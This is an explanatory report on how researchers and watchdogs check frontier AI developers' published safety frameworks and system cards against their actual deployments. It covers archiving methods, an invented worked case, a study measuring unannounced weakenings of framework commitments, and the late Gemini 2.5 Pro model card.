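# Using AI developers' own public statements to check whether deployments match safety claims

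## What developers promise, what they publish and how the two are compared

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on how they will test for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and what they will do if a model poses them. They also publish a lot about what they actually do with their models, in test reports, launch posts, job advertisements and recorded talks. Researchers, journalists and watchdog groups compare the two to check whether practice matches policy. They can do this without access to internal company records, but the lack of access is also the main limit on what they can find, because much of what the policies govern happens in private.

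The first of these policies appeared in September 2023. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea that year and now surveys the published policies. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. At least eight of the twenty signatories therefore had no published policy for outsiders to check.

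### The documents

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are all known as safety frameworks. Most safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. For example, a model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At Critical, the safeguards must be in place while the model is still in development.

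Some frameworks contain less that can be checked. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks (those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have none) and conditions for halting development in eight.

A system card is the report a developer publishes about one model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually at launch. Some developers call it a model card. The framework sets out what the developer will do with its models in general, and the system card is the developer's account of what it did with this one. A risk report covers the developer's models together and comes out periodically, whether or not there is a launch, so it can cover a model that only the developer's staff use and that may never get a system card.

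A developer's safety promises may be spread across several documents. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework remained in force and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has two policies, a Frontier Compliance Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how such policies change. Developers also make promises outside their policies. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to releasing its test results for "major deployments", but the clause does not define the term. In the post announcing that framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release. If it released a frontier model without findings, it would break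 the promise in the post, but it could argue that the framework's commitment did not apply because the release was minor.

### Who has the model

Much of the disagreement in this field is about what "deploy" means. Internal deployment means that a developer gives a model to its own staff or runs it inside its own systems. Limited external deployment means that the developer gives the model to selected outside organisations before or instead of a general release. A developer can also release a model in a way that the developer's own framework treats as public.

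Risks and duties differ between internal and external deployment. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of November 2026, OpenAI describes separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model with High cybersecurity ability needs safeguards against malicious users before external deployment, and safeguards against its own misbehavior before "large-scale internal deployment". The same model can therefore fall under different clauses at different times, so an outsider checking either clause has to know who had access to the model on which day.

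California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A private preview for ten paying customers is therefore a deployment, but a month of testing by an outside laboratory is not, nor is use by the developer's own staff. Company frameworks need not follow this definition, and some leave the term undefined.

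### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets disclosure duties for developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes the disclosure duties, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, contains the full text.

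A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework, and review it at least once a year. If it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough. The developer may redact material for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, but where those reasons allow, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

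Two other provisions are important for outside checking. The first bars a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The second makes failure to comply with the framework a violation, for which only the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty, of up to $1 million. Commitments that a company first made voluntarily are therefore legally binding for as long as they remain in its framework.

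The Act gives the public little information about internal deployment. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Act exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) commits signatories to a framework and to a changelog that gives each update's version number and date and explains how and why the text changed. Signatories also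 agree to give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to the framework, and to each update, within five business days of confirming it.

The public gets less information than the AI Office does. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the publication clause, in which signatories promise to publish only a summarised version of the framework, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories must also assess their own adherence to the framework at least every twelve months and list any departures from it. That list would be useful to outside checkers, but the publication clause covers only the framework and the reports on individual models.

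Neither regime requires a developer to identify each commitment it has changed. A justification can be truthful and still omit most of the edits. Zhu's silent revision rate measures how often this happens.

### Six steps

The comparison itself is simple to describe:

1. Save a dated copy of the policy in force.
2. Split it into single commitments.
3. Write down what the public would see if the developer kept each commitment, and what it would see if the developer broke it.
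4. Collect dated statements from other sources.
5. Put the statements and the policy versions on one timeline.
6. Give a verdict, and ask the developer for a reply.

There are four possible verdicts. "Consistent" means the public record fits the commitment, and "inconsistent" means the record conflicts with it. "Ambiguous" means the facts are clear enough, but the wording allows two readings that lead to different answers. "Not decidable" means the wording is clear enough, but the facts needed to settle the matter are not public. The last two are easy to confuse, but ambiguity calls for better drafting, while undecidability calls for more disclosure.

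### Saving the policy in force

The first step in checking a deployment against a developer's promise is to establish which version of the promise was in force at the time, and skipping it can invalidate the whole comparison. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a model with Critical cybersecurity ability until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold. Two weeks earlier, eWeek had reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that the company was preparing another version of the framework. Whether OpenAI kept to the halting clause depends on which text was in force on each day of Astra's development, and on when the company specified the safeguards. A reader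 who downloads the current policy a year later may not find the clause in it.

Version numbers also don't settle which text a reader has. While assembling every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks, Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label, without a new identifier. Two people could therefore have different documents under the same name. Fourteen of the files in the collection came from the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages, and Zhu could not find three versions known to have existed. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has a changelog describing four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the portal that hosts them, so readers cannot check the changes it reports.

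War crimes investigators faced this problem earlier, when videos and posts disappeared before a court could see them. The standard guide is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. Much of it doesn't apply to corporate policy documents, but its advice on capturing online material applies almost unchanged. At a minimum, an investigator collecting evidence for court records the web address, saves the page's source code, and takes an image of the full page with the date and time. It is also good practice to save any embedded files and to record the name of the person who made the copy, a time stamp from an accurate clock, and a hash.

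A hash is a short string that a program computes from the contents of a file. Zhu uses a common type, SHA-256, which yields 64 characters however long the file is. Changing even one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same string. If an investigator records the hash on the day of capture, anyone can recompute it later to confirm that the copy hasn't changed.

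A hash can show that a copy has not changed since it was captured, but not that the developer ever published the file. A dishonest investigator could alter a policy before hashing it. An archive capture provides the missing evidence, because an independent organisation has recorded that a given address served a given page on a given date. It helps to use both, and to request the archive capture on the same day as the download. If a developer exports the same words to a new PDF, the hash will change, so when two hashes differ, investigators need to compare the texts to find out whether a commitment changed.

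OHCHR recommends keeping an untouched evidentiary copy separate from the working copy that the investigator annotates, and logging who has handled each item. It also repeats information technologists' usual advice to keep at least three copies on at least two types of storage, with one copy in a different location. Storing a policy PDF this way takes a few minutes.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer called Tarn has a framework dated 3 February that contains this sentence: "We assess each frontier model for severe risks and publish a risk discussion when we deploy it." In May, Tarn releases a model called T3.

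The sentence contains two commitments, one to assess and one to publish, and Tarn could keep either without the other. Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may", and treats a flat present tense such as "we publish" as the strongest kind. The study also lists six respects in which a commitment can bind, which make a useful checklist: its scope, its trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, how much the developer will disclose, and what consequence follows. The scope of Tarn's promise to publish is each frontier model, and the trigger is deployment, but the sentence doesn't specify how long or detailed a "risk discussion" has to be.

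The investigator next predicts what the public record would show if Tarn kept each promise and if it broke it. If Tarn keeps the promise to publish, there will be a public document that discusses T3's risks, dated no later than the first deployment. If Tarn breaks it, there will be no such document, or there will be signs that somebody had T3 before the document appeared. Outsiders can tell these outcomes apart, so the commitment is worth checking. The promise to assess is harder to check, because outsiders cannot see whether Tarn ran the tests as described. A system card with test results would fit a kept promise, but a company that cut corners might publish much the same card. When a kept promise and a broken one would look alike, collecting more evidence will not help, and the investigator may as well record "not decidable" and move on. (The likelihood ratio is a formal way to compare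 how probable the evidence is if the promise was kept with how probable it is if the promise was broken.) Writing the predictions down before the search also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever turned up was what a breach would look like.

The search then turns up three items. At a conference on 14 April, a Tarn engineer mentions that all of Tarn's engineers have written code with T3 since early March. On 20 May Tarn releases T3 to the public, with a system card that includes a chapter on risks. That day's launch post quotes a bank as saying its fraud team has run T3 "since March". OHCHR advises investigators to record the search terms that led to relevant material, to label assumptions, and to think in advance about what would exonerate as well as incriminate. It also warns against circular reporting, so five news stories that repeat Tarn's launch post count as one source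 for the bank's date.

Each item on the timeline needs both the date of the statement and the date of the event it describes. The engineer, for example, spoke in April about March. The policy versions go on the same timeline, since the version in force in March governs what Tarn did that month. If Tarn rewrites the sentence on 2 June to read "when we make a model generally available", the new wording does not affect T3.

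With the timeline complete, whether Tarn kept its promise to publish depends on what "deploy" means in its framework and on how much it disclosed in the launch post.

| Meaning of "deploy" in the framework | What the record shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Release to the general public | Release and risk chapter both on 20 May | Consistent |
| Any use by a third party | Bank used T3 from March; risk chapter on 20 May | Inconsistent |
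| No definition | Bank's use counts on one reading and not on the other | Ambiguous |
| Any use by a third party, but the launch post gives no date for the bank | Nothing public shows when the bank began | Not decidable |

A verdict of "consistent" is stronger evidence of compliance for some commitments than for others. Outsiders can see when something is published, so if the dates line up, Tarn almost certainly kept its promise to publish. For a promise about internal security, the same verdict would mean little more than that nobody had found evidence to the contrary.

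The investigator writes to Tarn before publishing anything. Tarn might answer that the bank was evaluating T3 for Tarn, and under a definition like California's, access mainly for evaluation is not deployment. That could overturn a verdict of "inconsistent", but the bank's own account of a fraud team running the model is hard to reconcile with that answer, so the investigator should report both. The investigator adds the reply to the timeline with its date, like any other statement. If Tarn is a large developer under SB 53, its answer is also a statement about compliance with its framework, so the ban on materially false statements applies. That gives Tarn a reason to answer carefully, or perhaps not to answer at all. If Tarn does not reply, the verdict does not change.

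### Broken commitments, false statements and gaps

A mismatch often doesn't show that the company "broke its promise", though people who find one tend to say so. The case of T3 can yield three separate findings, each of which needs its own evidence.

Tarn broke a commitment if its framework counts the bank's use as deployment and the risk discussion came two months late. To show this, the investigator needs the version of the framework in force in March and a reliable date for the bank's access. Tarn's later statements don't affect whether it broke the commitment.

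Tarn could make a false statement even if it kept every commitment in its framework. Suppose that in June its chief executive tells an interviewer that nobody outside the company used T3 before Tarn had published its risks. The bank's account would contradict this, whatever "deploy" means. A company can also break a commitment without making a false statement, for example by publishing late and openly admitting it. SB 53 treats false statements and broken commitments separately. Its good-faith exception protects a developer that made an honest and reasonable mistake in describing its compliance. The law has no such exception for failing to comply, though the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

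Tarn's engineering staff used T3 from early March, while Tarn had published nothing about its risks. If Tarn's framework requires publication only when third parties use a model, no commitment covers this internal use. A critic can still argue that Tarn should have published something, since a model can also do harm inside a company, but that is a criticism of what the framework omits rather than evidence that Tarn breached it.

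OpenAI's frameworks have gaps of this sort. Its Preparedness Framework covers a new deployment, including an internal one, if the model could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks an earlier safeguards report does not address. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. Evidence that OpenAI's staff have used an unreleased model for months would reveal something about the company's practice, but to establish a breach, a critic would also have to show that the model fell within one of those clauses and that OpenAI did not do something the clause required.

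## Tracking changes in the safety policies themselves

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days later than the three-month interval in its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed. It said the delay had allowed better testing. At the same time, it released a new version of the policy that extended the interval to six months. The missed deadline is visible only to someone who checks those evaluations against the old version.

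Anthropic explained this change openly, so outsiders can reconstruct what happened. Developers also make changes without mentioning them, and then a checker who has only the current text "inherits every silent change as the new baseline", as Zhu puts it. To prevent this, somebody has to save dated copies and compare them. Comparing them is slow because a framework contains dozens of commitments and one revision can alter most of them.

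### Measuring what developers disclose

In September 2026, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared successive versions of safety frameworks across the industry. The collection holds 43 versions of twelve companies' frameworks. Only seven companies had published two or more labelled versions. Those versions form nineteen consecutive pairs, and Zhu traced twelve of the pairs commitment by commitment.

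For each pair, Zhu listed the commitments in the earlier version and looked for their counterparts in the later one. A commitment could stay the same, become stronger or weaker, disappear, or move to another document. Zhu also searched the later version for new commitments. The resulting table lists 710 commitments with the wording from both versions.

A change is material if it alters one of the six respects in which a commitment can bind, such as its scope or its trigger. Changing "will" to "aim to", or "aim to" to "may", counts as material, but rewording at the same strength doesn't. If a commitment becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu records it as weakened.

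Zhu then read the developer's own account of the revision, which might be a changelog, an announcement post or a redline (a marked-up copy showing every textual change). Zhu counted a material change as "announced" if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. For example, Meta wrote in its 2026 changelog that the measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

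A change is "partially announced" if the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises one every twelve. Its changelog lists "adjusting the update cadence", without specifying whether the discussions became more or less frequent. A change is "silent" if the developer published an account that doesn't identify the change even in general terms.

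The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. Partial announcements could count either way, so Zhu calculates the rate twice. If M is the number of material changes, P the number partially announced and S the number silent, then:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

The strict rate treats a partial announcement as a failure to disclose, and the lenient rate gives the developer credit for it.

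### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was the company's first framework. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced it with version 2, which has a twelve-item change log in an appendix. Zhu traced 41 commitments from the Beta. Nine kept their substance, two became stronger, and the other 30 became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. OpenAI also added ten. That makes 42 material changes, of which Zhu coded 18 as announced, 14 as partially announced and 10 as silent:

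strict rate = (10 + 14) / 42 = 24 / 42 = 0.57

lenient rate = 10 / 42 = 0.24

A reader relying on OpenAI's account would therefore have learned what happened to fewer than half of the commitments that changed. The figure is imprecise because there were only 42 changes, and the 95% confidence interval for the strict rate is 42% to 71%.

Some changes are easy to find in the change log. In the Beta, OpenAI planned safety drills at least once a year, and item 10 of the log begins "Deprioritize safety drills". Readers can find other changes only by comparing the two texts. In the Beta, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. In version 2, it will work with outside evaluators only if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible", a change that none of the log's twelve items mentions.

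In the Beta, OpenAI also promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluation results, and that it would rerun its evaluations whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled. Neither promise has a counterpart in version 2's sections on evaluation and outside participation, or an entry in the change log in Appendix A. Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, "Do not rely on Appendix A as a changelog."

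Zhu codes at least one change in this revision generously. Version 2 allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Zhu counts this change as announced because of item 11. But OpenAI presents that item as a clarification and writes of "maintaining responsible safeguards", so a reader could easily miss that OpenAI can now lower the requirements. Fortune (2025) reported more bluntly that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

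Comparing keywords instead of commitments can also mislead. Fortune reported that OpenAI, which had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk", would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate precautions. Both parts of that report are accurate, but the labels come from different scales. "Medium" in the Beta described a model's risk after safeguards, whereas "High" in version 2 describes its ability before them. Even under the Beta, OpenAI could release a model that scored high before safeguards if they brought its score down to medium. Version 2 replaced that requirement with one that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk in OpenAI's judgement.

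In its announcement, OpenAI said the update brought "stronger requirements" for that test. Zhu's count suggests otherwise, but it weights every commitment equally and does not measure quality. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman judged version 2 "clearly better" than the Beta because it connects evaluations and safeguards more sensibly and highlights the risk of misaligned models in internal use. Stein-Perlman also thought it underspecified and "totally inadequate".

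### Results across the industry

Developers published an account for eight of the twelve revisions that Zhu traced.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
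| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The other four revisions are all xAI's, and xAI published no account of any of them. Because the rate measures how complete an account is, xAI has no rate and is left out of the headline figures, even though it explained the least. Its four revisions contain 88 material changes. Counting them all as silent would raise the overall strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. One of these changes removed a number that outsiders could check. Until June 2026, xAI's criterion for deployment was that a model lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty.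 The new text replaces this with general language about whether risks are acceptable.

Longer accounts were not noticeably better. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 has more than 14,000 words and a strict rate of 67%, while DeepMind's account of version 3.1 has 358 words and a rate of 48% (lower is better). Zhu argues that the number of separate items matters more than length, since the rate falls as the number of items rises (a rank correlation of −0.58, against −0.24 for the number of words). The evidence for this is thin, because there are only eight revisions and the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes they had to cover. Itemised changelogs did somewhat better than narrative announcements, at 61% against 70%, but Zhu could not distinguish the difference from chance.

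Zhu also recorded the direction of each change, this time including xAI's. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If every one counts as a strengthening, the share falls to 48% of all changes. Counting them this way probably overstates how much the developers strengthened their policies, since a new commitment can be trivial.

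Weakenings were also harder to spot. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, so developers left the two kinds of change out of their accounts about equally often. But when developers did mention the area in which a commitment had changed, they were more likely to omit the direction of the change if the commitment had become weaker.

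### DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, from September 2025, a model reaches it if it "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially "from historical rates". In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that DeepMind had "sharpened" its threshold definitions. Zhu codes the change as partially announced because they said the definitions had changed but did not indicate that this one had lost its number.

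Under the old wording, an outsider with an estimate of the speed of AI progress could at least argue that DeepMind had reached the threshold. The new wording specifies neither a multiple nor a period for comparison. Two of the three edits alter the threshold. DeepMind replaced the specific baseline period with "historical rates" and removed the words "can or". On a literal reading, a model that could double the pace of AI research, but that nobody had yet used to do so, would have met the old threshold and would not meet the new one. The third edit dropped "2x", which DeepMind could say was only an example, and under Zhu's own rules dropping an example is not a material change.

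On the strict reading, all 17 weakenings in this revision were unannounced, compared with four of the seven strengthenings. The first item in DeepMind's list of key updates was a new threshold for harmful manipulation.

Version 3.1 followed in April 2026. It was the first version without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a newsletter's analysis of the update. DeepMind instead added a short passage about it to the September 2025 post. The public explanation of version 3.1 is therefore on a page dated seven months earlier, which is a good reason to save the announcements as well as the policies. The newsletter judged the update an improvement overall, and Zhu's figures support that judgment, since only 6 of the 16 changes to existing commitments weakened them.

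### Anthropic's redlines

Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines, and it has published them for five revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu reports this as five out of seven, but the study's list of version pairs contains eight Anthropic revisions, so five out of eight is the better count. The largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0 in February 2026, has no redline.

The main change in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was to drop the commitment to pause development whenever the company could not meet its own safety requirements. Anthropic openly explained its reasons at length. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports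 another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

Smaller changes got less attention. Of the 86 material changes in version 3.0, 58 were silent on the strict reading and 27 even on the lenient one. Without mentioning it, Anthropic dropped its promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but for which it had not yet worked out thresholds.

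Anthropic moved its plans for security audits to the Frontier Compliance Framework, where they are vaguer. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected independent validation, sample-based audits and periodic testing by well-known experts. The compliance framework states that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as legally binding but vague, and the Responsible Scaling Policy as detailed but voluntary. If that is right, the audit commitment gained some legal force in the move, though it lost most of its detail.

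Zhu used a smaller revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, to test how much a redline adds. Anthropic described that revision as two clarifications that did not significantly change the substance, plus some edits for style and clarity. Zhu counted five material changes, four weakenings and one addition, all of which the redline marks. Someone who read only Anthropic's two written summaries would have missed two of these changes on the strict reading, including one to the wording that determines when an internal model needs a risk report.

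Redlines show every edit but don't indicate which ones matter. This one has fifteen marked passages, six of them purely editorial. For two of the five material changes, Anthropic gave no written explanation of whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker, so readers had to work that out themselves.

### How far to trust the figures

The coding depends on judgement, and no second person checked it. A Claude model helped Zhu with the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. The same model repeated the full coding three times, and Zhu re-examined all 249 rows on which any run disagreed with the existing codes. Fresh copies of the model coded those rows again without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 rows.

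Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The two other models' ratings closely matched Zhu's on whether a change was material and which way it went, with agreement scores of 0.92 or more. On whether the developer had announced the change, the scores were only 0.59 and 0.60, below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

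It is hard to decide whether some changes count as announced. For example, Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to deleting a model's weights in some circumstances, and version 3.0 does not. Zhu first coded this change as partially announced, because Anthropic had explained in general terms that it was loosening its unilateral commitments. Zhu later changed the code to announced. Another reader might reasonably object that nobody could tell from that explanation that the commitment to delete weights had been removed.

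The strict rate was fairly stable under these checks. On the shared sample, the other two models produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, against 58% under Zhu's codes. The lenient rate was much less stable. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, mostly because silent changes were reclassified as partially announced. The strict rate is therefore the better single number to use, though it is approximate.

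Every model used in the coding was a version of Anthropic's Claude, and 165 of the 392 changes come from Anthropic's revisions. Anthropic's rates are close to the average, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but the study can't rule it out. Checking for it with a second human coder or another company's model would be easy, and Zhu has released the materials needed.

The rate also depends on whether one counts commitments or sections. Suppose a developer loosens five commitments in one section and its changelog mentions only one of them. Four of the five changes are silent if each commitment is counted separately, but the section as a whole counts as announced. When Zhu counted by section, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%. The commitment-level rates are more relevant to someone checking a particular promise.

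The gap between weakenings and strengthenings also calls for some caution, because Zhu's significance test (p = 0.022) treats the changes as independent, although changes in the same revision share an author and an account. Comparing the two within each revision avoids this problem, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. If weakenings and strengthenings were equally likely to be silent, at least seven of the eight revisions would differ in the same direction about 7% of the time, so the pattern is suggestive but not conclusive.

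None of this establishes that developers hide weakenings on purpose. Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The first is "structural secrecy", in which specialisation prevents anyone from seeing the whole picture, as in Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster. In that case, the people who write a changelog record the changes they meant to make and overlook the rest, and they should overlook strengthenings as often as weakenings. The second is "decoupling", in which an organisation maintains a formal display that is separate from what it does. Such an organisation would advertise what it adds and say less about what it loosens.

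Zhu thinks the results fit decoupling better, but allows that changelog writers may just be proud of their new measures. Since the gap disappears on the lenient reading, the evidence against plain oversight is modest. We also have no comparable figure for other regulated industries, so we can't tell whether 64% is unusually high.

### Watching for changes as they happen

Zhu's study stops in the summer of 2026, and somebody has to repeat the work whenever a new version comes out. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, does this with its AI Policy Watchtower, which continuously logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, explains that it also records apparent violations.

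The Midas Project found that Anthropic had removed several voluntary commitments from its transparency hub. Anthropic made these commitments with the Biden administration in 2023, outside any safety framework, and they included a pledge to share information about managing AI risks. Anthropic appeared to have given no notice of the removal and did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Zhu's collection covers only the frameworks and a few companion documents, so the study could not have measured this removal.

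Continuous monitoring can also catch changes made without a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with an edited file still labelled 1.1. Among other edits, Meta deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covers, so it no longer applied to models that only equalled the best existing ones.

Open Terms Archive applies a similar method to other documents. It has tracked the published terms of generative AI services since November 2025 and checks 56 sets of terms from 12 services twice a day. Software can detect every edit this way, but a person still has to decide whether an edit changed a commitment. The Watchtower makes such judgements, but it has no published codebook and no test of whether two readers would agree. Gallagher uses its findings to argue that companies should not write their own standards. The Watchtower's entries are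 best treated as leads to check against saved copies.

The next important revision may be OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way in August. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached a Critical level. Astra has since reached that level. OpenAI stated the update as an expectation, so failing to meet it would be less serious than breaking a promise.

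### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes legally requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Currently, a general description can satisfy both California's law and the EU's code. The strict rate of silence did not fall after California's law took effect: it was 60% for the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% for the five after, although eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect.

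The burden would be small, because a developer that rewrites its policy already has both texts and knows what it intended. Anthropic's redlines show that frequent publication is practical. The November 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for developers, has a changelog section that the August version lacked. European regulators wouldn't have to wait for a new duty on developers, since the AI Office receives every update from signatories to the code and could calculate the silent revision rate itself.

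Deciding what counts as material is harder. California's law doesn't define "material modification", and Anthropic and Zhu disagreed about whether version 3.1 changed anything of substance. A developer that regards an edit as a clarification would leave it off the list in good faith. Zhu also suggests that publishing a redline would automatically satisfy the duty, but this seems to conflict with the requirement to state each change's direction, which a redline doesn't do. Requiring both a redline and a list would work better, because readers could use the redline to check that the list is complete and the list to understand what the edits mean.

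Even a complete and accurate list of changes wouldn't stop a developer from weakening its safety policy. Anthropic fully disclosed that it was ending its pause commitment, so a duty to list changes would not have prevented that decision. Gallagher argues that checking compliance achieves little if the standards are weak, and wants independent bodies, rather than developers, to write them.

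## Checking system cards against the policy in force

Once a checker has the right version of a policy, the most direct check is to compare it with the system card, because the card is the developer's own account of what it did with one model. The comparison can expose three faults: a promised card may be missing, a card may contain a result that the policy rules out, or a developer may use the card to announce that a rule is narrower than its wording suggests. The three well-documented cases below, in order of date, illustrate one fault each.

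### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a missing card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model so far, without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the release with three promises Google had made. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and adversarial testing. In October 2023 it signed up to a G7 code of conduct that includes public reporting on what AI systems can and cannot do. In Seoul in May 2024 it promised to be open about its risk assessments and to explain any part that governments and other outsiders played in them.

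All three promises come from political meetings rather than from Google DeepMind's own framework, so someone who read only the framework would have missed them.

On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published a card, and it had not answered when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Google also told TechCrunch that month that it had not published a card because it regarded the release as experimental, and that it planned to publish one when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

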